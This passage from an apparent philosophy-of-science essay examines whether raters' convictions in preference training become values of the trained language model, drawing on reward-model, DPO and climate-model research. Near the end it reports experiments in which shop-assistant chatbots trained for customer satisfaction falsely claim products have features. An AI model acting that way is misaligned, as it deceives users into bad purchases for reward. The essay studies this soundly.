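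The researchers then removed that step and scaled the rewards to keep training stable. As the required accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the retrained model's abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still short of the 90 required. The earlier failure shows how a developer can weigh the harm of errors properly in its own reasoning and still train a model whose answers do not reflect that harm. Stating the threshold only in the prompt is also unreliable. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47 per cent of items although the threshold was only 10 per cent.

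*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) takes an approach closer to Jeffrey's suggestion that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The model outputs a confidence level with each answer, and the reward penalises both confident errors and correct answers given with low confidence. Readers can then set their own threshold for accepting an answer.

All these rewards depend on knowing the correct answer. Reward models that learn from preferences are much worse at reflecting how well founded an answer is. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers, adding a phrase to some answers saying that the speaker was not entirely sure. A reward model that tracked the truth would score a wrong answer higher with this hedge than without it, but all five scored wrong answers higher without it. When the correct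 answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

The researchers then found the direction in each model's activations that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions whose answers they had ranked correctly, and hedged answers higher on those they had ranked wrongly. The models apparently contained some information about which answers were well founded, but a general bonus for directness had masked it. A reward model can therefore register something like strength of evidence, but a developer cannot assume that ordinary preference training will make the model's scores depend on it.

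### Differences among raters that the data hide

A reward model also has to combine raters who disagree, usually without any record of who gave which label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's convictions. They prove that if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, a reward model fitted by the Bradley-Terry method ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives.

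This can produce a ranking that most raters would reject. With a third answer, C, which calls the additive unsafe, three out of five raters might rank the answers A, B, C while the other two rank them B, C, A. Most raters then prefer A to B. But A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against each rival, for an average of 60 per cent, whereas B wins 40 per cent against A and all of its comparisons against C, for an average of 70 per cent. B therefore gets the highest reward. If the developer had left out C, which no rater ranks first, A would have got the highest reward. B's higher reward does not correspond to any reason that the majority holds.

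Borda counts also give raters an incentive to misreport, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the three raters who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins. Their labels would then misstate their preferences as well as omit their reasons.

Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant and 20 per cent each gain 10, mentioning it brings an average gain of 1.2 units, but four in five labels will favour leaving it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons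 there are. In the additive case, a rater who fears serious harm to children counts no more than one who slightly prefers confident prose.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias et al., 2025) lists hidden personal characteristics among the sources of omitted-variable bias, the distortion that arises when an analysis leaves out a factor that influenced the data. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces ordinary sampling error but not this bias.

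As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training the reward model to output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of their model, the answers themselves accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores when it was trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77 per cent with the harmlessness labels alone, and 53 per cent with both. The method had detected the raters' different criteria without being given any information about them. A developer who saw a wide range of scores for answer A could similarly tell that raters differ about the additive, but not whether they differ in how much evidence they want or in how they feel about processed food.

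### Training without a separate reward model

In direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, there is no separate reward model to examine. They rearranged the formula for the optimum so that the reward becomes a property of the language model:

reward = β × ln(new probability / reference probability) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when two answers are compared. In the worked example with a β of 0.5, training raised the odds of A fourfold, so the reward gap is 0.5 × ln 4, which is ln 2 again. The developer can therefore train the language model directly on the labels, and in the ideal case it will give the same answers as a model trained with a separate reward model.

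Two methods could start from the same labels and produce the same slant even though only one uses a separate reward model, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the reward model does the reasoning. A defender might reply that under direct preference optimisation the trained model does this reasoning itself, and the paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a reward model". But this implicit reward is only a ratio of probabilities. Under mild conditions, one can calculate it for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other, so an implicit reward is not evidence that a model has judged anything.

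### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, made that calculation for Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemma models. They asked what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and calculated the reward for each answer that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model. "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" nearly the lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models.

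The result matters for preference training because a reward model usually begins as a language model. The developer adapts it to output scores, then fits it to raters' labels. The researchers tested ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (individual achievement, with words such as "success") and communion (relationships, with words such as "family"). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher, with medium effect sizes (Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, five of the ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models were about communion and none were about agency. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 for communion and 2.33 for agency.

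Those reward models might have differed because their developers used different labels. To rule this out, the researchers trained their own from a Llama and a Gemma model with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. With a different dataset, mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method deliberately preserves features of the original model, which may have kept the gap open.

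An investigator could easily mistake such an inherited value for a rater's. If a reward model scores doubtful answers about additives too highly, the raters may have distrusted industrial food, or the language model may have learned to associate "additive" with "harm" from its pre-training text. In the second case, the slant could exist even if every rater had judged the toxicology correctly. The slant could also affect the result twice, because the reference probabilities come from pre-training too. The 0.4 in the worked example might already be too low before the reward model lowers it further.

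The experiment suggests that a developer can check this by fitting reward models to the same labels, starting from different language models. Any difference between the reward models cannot come from the raters. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the raters were responsible, since the language models may have been trained on much of the same text. The study's main tests used only one-word answers, and the reward models it trained had only two or three billion parameters. It did not test factual questions like the one about the additive.

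### Reward models that write reasons

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write out a comparison of two answers before giving a verdict. They look more like reasoners than models that return only a number. Such a model could write that answer A overlooks a study, or that a false assurance would do serious harm, and a developer could then check what it wrote.

The written reasons often fail to support the verdict, even when the verdict is right. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for short advertisements with a limit of 100, which the expert rater took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same answer as the expert. The reasons o3 gave included that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and they matched three of the expert's four. Those o3-mini gave listed emojis and clear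 labels as strengths, and matched none. The best of the 19 models tested matched only about 40 per cent of experts' reasons.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with unsound reasons. On one dataset, the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons ranged from 5.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 59.0 per cent for RRM-32B, a specialised reward model. The first figure is probably too low, because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the others matched them, but stronger models generally did better. The quality of the reasons seemed to matter for training. RRM-32B and another model, Qwen3-14B, chose the right answer about equally often (74.7 and 74.1 per cent), though RRM-32B's reasons were worse. A language model trained with RRM-32B's verdicts deteriorated sharply, while one trained with Qwen3-14B's kept improving.

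One explanation is that the right verdict between two answers is easy to guess. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right solution of a maths problem, which has many possible wrong answers, but can easily lead to the right choice between two texts. They typically found flawed critiques behind 20 to 30 per cent of correct verdicts.

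Training a generative reward model on labels alone can make its reasons worse. In an experiment by Wang, Liu and colleagues, such training lowered the match with experts' reasons from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76 to 61.97 per cent. When the researchers also rewarded the model for giving the experts' reasons, the match rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared. The model predicted the labels nearly equally well during training either way, so a developer who monitored only its verdicts would have missed the difference in its reasons.

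A close match with human reasons does not show that those reasons produced the verdict. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning. Generative reward models are still better candidates for the reasoner, because their output identifies the evidence they relied on, and a tester can change that evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

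Reward models could preserve more of what raters thought if raters wrote down their reasons. But most preference datasets contain only labels, and even a reward model trained on written reasons would ordinarily pass only its verdict or score to the next stage of training. If a rater wrote that people worry too much about processed food, the reward model could reproduce that reason word for word, but training would still use only a number to adjust the language model.

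## The trained model: holding a value or showing its effects

Training uses that number to adjust the language model's parameters, the stored quantities that determine which words it is likely to write. Suppose raters who distrust industrial food preferred answer B, and the trained model now tells users the evidence on the additive does not settle the question. Distrust was a value in the raters' reasoning, but it is less clear whether it is now a value in the model's reasoning. Three answers are plausible.

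The raters' distrust of additives may be only an external cause. It shaped the model, as Keira's frugality shaped the list Randall chose from, but the model does not weigh it. Or training may have given the model an acquired value, a disposition that works in its reasoning much as distrust does in a person's. Or the distrust may show in the model's answers without being part of anyone's reasoning, because the raters have finished their work and the model produces its answers without reasoning about additives.

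### An external cause

If we extend it to raters, Sterkenburg's argument in *Values in Machine Learning* supports the view that the distrust belongs to them and not to the model, whose answers are one effect of that distrust. He takes claims about the values in an algorithm to be claims about its engineers' choices, and he is not sure what it would mean for the algorithm itself to choose. He also finds it uninteresting that values causally influence algorithms, since people build every algorithm in practical use to solve a problem they care about.

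But Sterkenburg's example of an actual algorithm is a classic program for recognising digits, which gives no reasons for its output. A language model can write several paragraphs comparing studies before it reaches a verdict, so it is less obvious that only people's choices matter.

The external-cause answer could still be right about such a model if the raters' distrust of industry affected which studies the model used but not how it assessed them. Suppose the raters regularly rejected answers that cited studies paid for by manufacturers. The trained model would then seldom mention those studies and would base its answers on the remaining ones. A toxicologist with no opinion of the food industry might also choose B after reading only the remaining studies. If a user pasted the missing studies into the question, the model would assess them like any others and switch to A.

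Removing this one value from the model would not make it value-free. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, separates values that influence an algorithm through its data or its engineers from values that are part of how it draws conclusions. She argues that some values must be of the second kind, because data never determine a single conclusion and someone has to decide which errors are tolerable. Even if the developer removed all of the raters' distrust, the model would still need some cut-off for writing A.

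### A disposition learned from others

Values that people hold as their own often come from someone else. Elliott discusses an example from the philosopher John Heil, in which a child learns to regard evidence against his friends "in a special light" and so is slow to think ill of them. Heil compares forming beliefs well with acting virtuously, because both depend on trained habits that let a person judge a situation almost automatically. The training usually aims at accuracy, but a moral concern may sometimes be a reason to adjust a habit. Heil, writing in 1983, called the process "fine-tuning".

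The child may not remember learning this loyalty, and he may never have chosen it. But when a classmate accuses his friend of theft, the loyalty affects how he treats the accusation, so it would be odd to say that it belongs only to his parents. Whether a disposition is someone's own value depends on what it does now, so a disposition learned from others can be one, and a disposition caused by a value may not be. If the parents moved to a cheap town to save money and the child picked up the local accent, their thrift caused the accent, but the accent isn't thrifty.

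Elliott uses the example to show how hard this can be to work out. The child might demand more proof before believing the accusation. He might count his friendship as evidence of innocence, or see each piece of evidence as weaker than it is. He might also fit the pieces together differently, which is harder to express in a formula.

A model's disposition to doubt additives could work in the same ways. Suppose the odds that an additive is safe start at even, and each good study multiplies them by 4. A model without this disposition says yes without qualification once the odds reach 4 to 1. The table compares it with three models that have learned to be doubtful.

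| Effect of the disposition | Studies needed for a yes | Probability after three studies | Probability after six studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| Requires odds of 64 to 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.9998 |
| Counts the distrust as contrary evidence, so the odds start at 1 to 16 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.996 |
| Discounts each study, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.6 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

All three doubtful models answer yes after the third study, so only their probabilities would show how they differ. The model with the stricter standard gives the same probability as the unaffected model, which is how a value in an indirect role should work. The other two give lower probabilities because the distrust has distorted their assessment of the evidence. In one of them, the distrust counts as a fixed amount of contrary evidence, which further studies soon outweigh, so that model could pass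 the uncertainty test.

The comparison also assumes that the probability a model states is the one that determines its verdict. We would usually take that for granted with a person.

### Ascribing values from behaviour

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it. Daniel Dennett, who called this approach the intentional stance, recalled a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. That belief was not written anywhere in the code, but ascribing it helped predict the program's moves. On this view, if "it distrusts industrial additives" predicts a model's answers better than other descriptions do, then the model distrusts them in the same sense as a person does.

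The model might instead hedge on all health questions, or imitate the worried consumers in its training text. These descriptions predict the same answer about the original additive but different answers elsewhere. Suppose a plant extract and a synthetic additive have equally good safety records. A model that hedges on all health questions would hedge on both, whereas a model that distrusts industrial food would hedge only on the synthetic one. Distrust should also show in other ways, perhaps in which studies the model mentions, what substitutes it suggests, and how it describes a manufacturer's motives.

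Many philosophers think that having a value takes more than this. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, notes that it might require beliefs, desires, intentions, agency or self-awareness, which language models plausibly lack. He avoids the question by defining alignment in terms of behaviour. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "value", which no experiment could settle. But both sides can agree on whether a model's doubt extends to a synthetic additive that no rater judged.

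### How deep the disposition goes

Millière argues that preference training does not teach models to weigh conflicting considerations, which bears on whether it could produce anything like a value. People can weigh conflicting obligations against each other. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone has to break a promise to prevent a serious accident. The promise still counts for something, but preventing the accident counts for more. In Millière's account, preference training rewards certain kinds of answer to certain kinds of prompt, and if a prompt triggers two conflicting dispositions, its wording and framing determine which one the model follows.

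Millière cites research indicating that preference training mainly changes the first few words of a model's response to sensitive prompts, and that a little further training can undo its effects. He also examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes wrote out a concern in its reasoning and then gave an answer that didn't reflect it, so he doubts that the written concern had much effect.

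Suppose a patient asks whether to stop taking an essential medicine because it contains the additive. A person who distrusts additives could recognise that stopping the medicine is far more dangerous, and say so while still distrusting additives. On Millière's account, the model's distrust would be more like a reflex than a value, because it would warn or reassure the patient depending on whether "additive" or "essential medicine" influenced its response more strongly.

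Heil's example of the child is a reason not to conclude too much from this. The child's loyalty also works automatically, and Heil thinks good believers rely on trained habits most of the time. Millière accepts that people often answer from intuition and struggle to override it, especially under pressure. So a disposition can be a value even if its owner sometimes acts on it without deliberating. The important difference is that the child could later notice that loyalty had made him unfair to the classmate, and correct for it.

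Millière's evidence also concerns harmful requests, not factual questions, and it comes from models released by early 2025. It gives reason to expect that a rater's conviction will affect a model only shallowly, but a newer model that compares toxicology studies at length might absorb it more deeply.

### What training makes the answers for

A slant towards doubt in a model's answers is a malfunction if the answers are meant to be true, but a success if they are meant to please raters.

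*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) draws on philosophical theories of how brain states come to represent things. Some cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so. If such a cell fires when no edge is present, it misrepresents the scene. Learning can also create functions. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next piece of text, which it could do well whether or not the text is true. But in preference training, developers commonly tell raters to reward honest or truthful answers. Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the further function of producing factually correct statements.

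They add that a system can have this function and still often be wrong. Prey animals may frequently react as if a predator were present when there is none, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Hempel's formula recommends this pattern, but natural selection produced it without any animal having to compare the two errors. A language model could similarly have acquired a demanding standard of evidence from raters who were cautious because they had considered the harm of a false assurance, even if the model never considered that harm. The standard would have the same effect as a value in an indirect role.

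It is uncertain whether training selects for truth. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers about additives, preferring the more accurate answer in 80 and the more doubtful but less accurate one in 20. Training then rewards accuracy 80 times and the raters' preference all 100 times, so one could say that the model's function is to produce what raters prefer. The problem is worse when raters miss errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did in assertive answers.

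A defender of Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters' instructions set the goal and that the 20 labels were mistakes in teaching it, just as a history teacher who gets some dates wrong is still teaching history. This reply is stronger when the developer asked raters about accuracy than when it asked only which answer was better. The reply also depends on the developer's intention, which is not part of what training rewards.

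Neither function would make the distrust the model's own value. If the function is to produce true statements, the distrust interfered with training. If it is to please raters, the model produces what distrustful people like without necessarily sharing their distrust, just as a waiter can recommend dishes his customers like without sharing their tastes. Having a function also does not make something a reasoner. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that some models' words refer to things in the world, but *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that the former leaves open whether models understand language or have mental properties at all.

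In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) add a social requirement. They argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models that have only been pre-trained fail the first condition. Models tuned for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the model does not assert that the evidence is unsettled, so it does not accept that claim in the sense of asserting it for a purpose. Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses would then apply to people rather than to the model. Butlin and Viebahn note that people can use AI systems to generate assertions on their behalf, so a company might be asserting B through its model.

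Some papers take intermediate positions. *Chatting with Bots* classifies chatbots as "proto-assertors", which would let their answers count as something short of full assertion. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless and that users engage in a kind of make-believe when they treat them as meaningful. Users can still learn about the world this way, and Mallory connects the study of chatbots with the study of scientific instruments. An engineer may set a smoke alarm to go off too easily because missing a fire is worse than a false alarm. The alarm then has a cautious standard, which reflects the engineer's caution rather than any caution of its own.

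### Climate models and the priorities of past modellers

The smoke alarm had an engineer who chose its setting. Climate models are a better test of whether a value can be in a product and in nobody's current reasoning, because many scientists build them over decades. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that the values of earlier modellers influence the probabilities that scientists now assign to future climate change. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, reconstructs his argument in four steps:

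- Scientists calculate these probabilities from the spread of predictions that today's climate models produce.
- That spread depends on past choices, such as which physical process to add to a model next.
- Evidence often did not settle those choices, and social values filled the gap. Modellers gave priority to predicting surface temperature, for instance, because it matters to people.
- Scientists cannot now correct for the effects, because the choices are too numerous and interact in too many ways.

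It follows that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities, even if the scientists who calculate them do not consider those values at all.

Parker and Winsberg (2017), in *Values and evidence*, explain how past priorities can keep affecting a model's results after modellers' aims have changed. Suppose modellers once simplified one process to suit their aims, and later modellers represented a second process in a way that compensated for the resulting errors. Ten years later, the aims have changed, but scientists leave the first process alone because representing it more accurately might make the whole model perform worse. Had the earlier priorities been different, scientists with the same background knowledge would now arrive at different probabilities.

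Parker and Winsberg don't regard this as wishful thinking, because the values do not favour any particular conclusion. If a German weather agency prioritises predicting rain in Germany, that alone does not make its model more likely to predict rain in Hamburg tomorrow. The influence can still be unfair. African countries that rely on forecasts from North American and European models may get worse warnings of floods and droughts because nobody prioritised predicting their rainfall.

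A language model is also built in layers, since its developer may add preference training to a model that other people pre-trained, then use its answers to train a successor. A slant could remain after the raters have left and the company has changed its policy. Some of the values in these layers would resemble the weather agency's. If a developer collects more labels on baby food than on house paint because it cares about infants, the model may become more accurate about baby food without becoming biased towards any verdict. The raters' distrust is different because it favours B. Parker and Winsberg's case shows that a value can shape an assessment of evidence even if nobody is currently reasoning from it, but their reason for not worrying about wishful thinking does not apply to the raters' distrust.

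A developer that knows which raters distrusted additives can also retrain the model without their labels and compare the results, a remedy that climate scientists usually lack. Comparing its model with a competitor's would be less informative. Parker and Winsberg point out that models may agree because they share simplifications. Similarly, two companies' models may both answer B because the companies hired similar raters.

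In her earlier paper, Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates the influence of values, though she does not reject his conclusion. One of her objections is that practical considerations can settle choices that the evidence leaves open. Scientists may add a process to a model because they already have the code, because they know that process best, or because a leading group has added it. Similarly, a preference-trained language model may hedge about additives because its developer reused an old dataset that was easy to get, even if nobody involved cared about additives. So a slant alone does not show that a conviction caused it. But this objection doesn't apply where other evidence shows that the raters' distrust caused the slant.

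She also objects that Winsberg focuses on precise probabilities, which current knowledge of the climate cannot justify. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses broader categories. It calls a result "likely" if its probability is at least 66 per cent and "very likely" if at least 90 per cent. A small change in the models will often leave a result in the same category.

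This suggests that having a model state its probability in the panel's terms, rather than choose between two answers, can reduce the influence of raters' convictions. Suppose the distrust lowers a model's probability that an additive is safe from 0.85 to 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.8, a model choosing between A and B would switch from A to B, but a model using the panel's terms would say "likely" both times. The protection is limited, since a fall from 0.92 to 0.88 would change "very likely" to "likely", and a large enough slant would cross any boundary.

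Parker also observes that climate experts sometimes publish precise estimates that they don't fully endorse. A developer that releases a model without endorsing its answers about additives is in a similar position. If the raters never saw an answer, the developer doesn't endorse it, and the model can't be held accountable for it, an identifiable value may have influenced the answer without anyone holding that value as a reason for it.

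### Why the origin still matters

The origin of a disposition can affect how far we should trust the answers it produces, even though it does not determine the disposition's present role. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of irrelevant influences on belief. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as one that affects a belief without bearing on its truth. Its main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is. Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he might accept the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

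Almost every belief has some irrelevant influence in its history, so Vavova denies that such influences always undermine beliefs. They do so when they give us good reason, independent of the belief in question, to think we are mistaken. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video, read data on whether pets help chronically ill patients, and become convinced that pets help. The experimenters then reveal that half of the participants saw hidden images that primed them to read the data that way. A participant can't reply that pets do help and that she was therefore lucky not to be primed, because the experiment has called her judgment of the data into doubt.

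The same applies to someone who relies on a model. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the evidence on an additive is unsettled. A model without the raters' distrust answers B only if the evidence is unsettled, while a model with the distrust always answers B. If the user knows that the model lacks the distrust, an answer of B makes it certain that the evidence is unsettled. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the distrust, B raises the probability from 30 to only 46 per cent. The user needs to know where the model's disposition came from and how often it misleads, but not whether it counts as a value.

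Some influences of this kind do not call for a change of mind. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, argues that the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational response, and that this removes some worries about irrelevant influences. If two competent toxicologists could reasonably disagree over A and B, it is less troubling that raters' caution tipped the model towards B. Vavova replies that people can still violate their own standards. A model that accepted similar evidence about a plant extract but not about a synthetic additive would be inconsistent even if each standard was reasonable on its own. Yarandi, in *On the practical significance of irrelevant factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence is a reason to investigate but does not justify giving up the belief. A user in that position could read the toxicology before deciding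 whether to trust the model.

Vavova's principle also suggests a way to test the model itself. A person who learns that she may have been primed can recheck the data for mistakes. Similarly, a tester could tell a model that its raters distrusted industrial food and ask it to reassess the studies. If it only apologised and switched to A, it might just be pleasing the tester. If it identified a study it had undervalued, and changed its answer only where the evidence justified it, it would be doing some of what we expect of a reasoner.

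### What each answer requires of a model

The three answers predict different behaviour, but all are compatible with a model that answers B when someone first asks about the additive.

| Answer | What would have to be true of the model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The distrust is an external cause | The model lacks information that the raters' choices kept from it, but assesses evidence normally when it has it. | It still prefers B after someone supplies the missing studies and it describes them correctly. |
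| The distrust is an acquired value | One disposition affects how the model weighs evidence or how much it requires, and extends to new cases that a person with the distrust would also treat with suspicion. | The slant disappears when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. |
| The distrust is in the product only | The slant follows features of the training examples, such as wording or format, and the model's written reasons do not affect its verdict. | The verdict changes appropriately with the evidence and the stakes, and changing the reasons changes the verdict. |

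Giving the model good studies may not show whether its slant came from missing information or from an acquired value in an indirect role, because good studies would remove the first kind of slant and also reduce the second. A tester could distinguish them by holding the evidence fixed and changing how harmful a mistake would be. If the model has learned the raters' concern about false assurances, it should require stronger evidence to call an additive safe in baby food than to call it safe in a sweet that adults rarely eat. Missing information would not explain that difference. The tester would still need to compare the model with one trained without the raters' labels, because a model could have learned ordinary caution about infants from its pre-training text.

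## Testing whether the value still matters when the evidence is clear

A model that gives answer B when given no studies may lack information, apply a strict standard of proof, or produce doubt regardless of the evidence. Douglas's uncertainty test can identify the third case.

### The procedure

The tester keeps the question fixed, varies the evidence given with it from none to enough to leave no reasonable doubt, and records how often the model makes the claim at each level. As with raters, the conclusive cases matter most, because a strict standard of evidence could explain the answers at any lower level.

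The tester also needs results from the same model before preference training, since even a model without the slant will sometimes misread the evidence. The tester should also measure the model's beliefs separately from its answers, because training may have changed how the model assesses studies, or it may have taught the model to write doubtful answers about studies it assesses correctly. "Belief" here means whatever this separate measurement picks up, which need not be belief in the human sense.

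### Shop assistants with a product list

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, ran a similar procedure on chatbots for an online shop. (The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech indifferent to truth.) In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three options. The customer can see only the prices, while the chatbot's instructions also list the products' features.

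The researchers wrote three versions of every scenario, 3,600 in all, in which the cheapest product was listed with the feature, without it, or with no information about it. They varied the cheapest product because finding the feature at the lowest price would please the customer most, which makes a false claim about that product especially tempting to reward. They then compared two small Llama models before and after training for customers' immediate satisfaction. Another language model classified each answer as claiming that the product had the feature, claiming that it did not, or leaving the matter open.

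| Model | What the list said about the feature | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 10.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 63.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | Missing | 11.8% | 67.9% | 56.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Present | 76.5% | 94.5% | 18.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Not specified | 22.3% | 79.1% | 56.8 |
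| Llama-2-7B | Missing | 18.8% | 70.9% | 52.1 |

In one example, a customer needs a microwave with a quick-start button, and the list of three microwaves doesn't show whether the cheapest has one. Before training, the Llama 3 model pointed this out and recommended a different microwave. After training, it wrote that all three had the button and recommended the cheapest.

Training raised the Llama 3 model's false claims by 56 points when the list ruled the feature out and by 64 points when the list didn't mention it. If training had only taught the models to fill gaps in the evidence optimistically, false claims would have risen for unmentioned features but not for missing ones. The increase despite clear contrary evidence indicates that the value plays a direct role.

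The influence faded slightly. Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when the feature was unspecified and by about 16 when it was missing, a difference too large to be due to chance. But if the value played only an indirect role, the multiplier should have been close to 1 once the list made the answer clear.

Douglas's alternative explanation, that the reasoner weighs errors in an extreme way, is hard to believe here. Suppose the list leaves a 1 per cent chance that the product has the feature. By Hempel's formula, claiming it does would be reasonable only if wrongly denying the feature were more than 99 times as bad as wrongly promising it. But for a customer who cannot use the product without the feature, the false promise is probably worse.

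The facts still affected what the trained models claimed. The Llama 3 model claimed the feature more often when the product had it than when it did not, by 76 points before training and 30 points after. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) says preference training creates "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in it pushes a model towards accuracy. That goes too far even for these models, whose training rewarded only satisfaction.

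### Belief and claim

Liang and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by asking them a separate yes-or-no question about the feature and recording the probability of a "yes". Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 0 means the claims follow belief closely (or systematically reverse it, as a consistent liar's would), and an index near 1 means they hardly depend on it.

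Suppose a model gives each of five products a 0.9 probability of having a feature, and each of five others a 0.1 probability. If it claims the feature for only the five likely products, the index is 0. If its beliefs stay the same but it also claims the feature for two of the unlikely products, the index is 0.35, and with four of them it is 0.67. The measured index rose from 0.379 before training to 0.665 after it.

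After training, the models claimed features far more often than before, especially where their measured belief was low. The index would also have risen if training had scrambled the models' beliefs and left their claims unchanged, but their claims did change. The researchers infer that the models had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. This evidence suggests that the value affected what the models asserted much more than what they believed.

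Two of the readings Elliott identified lead to different conclusions about this result. On the reading about belief and acceptance, the wish to please customers had an indirect role, because it affected only what the models asserted. On the logical reading, the role looks direct. The second conclusion is more plausible, because a shop assistant who has read that a television lacks 8K resolution and promises it anyway has not applied a lenient standard of evidence. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that the difference between belief and acceptance is the right way to distinguish the two roles.

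It also means that accurate beliefs inside a model may not help its users. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, but states all 50 without qualification. Its internal confidence matches its accuracy, but a user who trusts its answers will be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

### Customers who could not see the list

The value in this experiment was customer satisfaction, but the training feedback suggests that the raters did not care more about pleasant answers than true ones. The feedback came from an earlier project, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in detail in *RLHS*. Instead of human raters, a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two shops and then chose the more satisfying service. Its choices matched the majority preference of human participants in all ten scenarios where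 the researchers compared them, which is an encouraging but small check.

The simulated customer wanted a product that had the feature. It preferred the false promise because it could not see the product list and so could not tell that the promise was false. In the terms used for raters, the chatbot's answer raised the customer's *p*. Nothing suggests that the customer gained from a false belief.

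As a remedy, the researchers simulated the purchase before asking for feedback and told the customer whether the product met the requirement. They scored each outcome at −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. For one version of the Llama 2 model, the average score was −0.71 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with feedback given after the simulated purchase. The remedy greatly reduced the false claims, although one model trained this way withheld information about two of the three products.

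People reacted in a similar way. In a study with 200 participants, users of the model trained on immediate feedback rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average, and users of the other model rated it 3.69. After participants learned whether their purchases met the requirement, the first model's average fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. Users of the first model regretted their purchases 64 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for users of the other.

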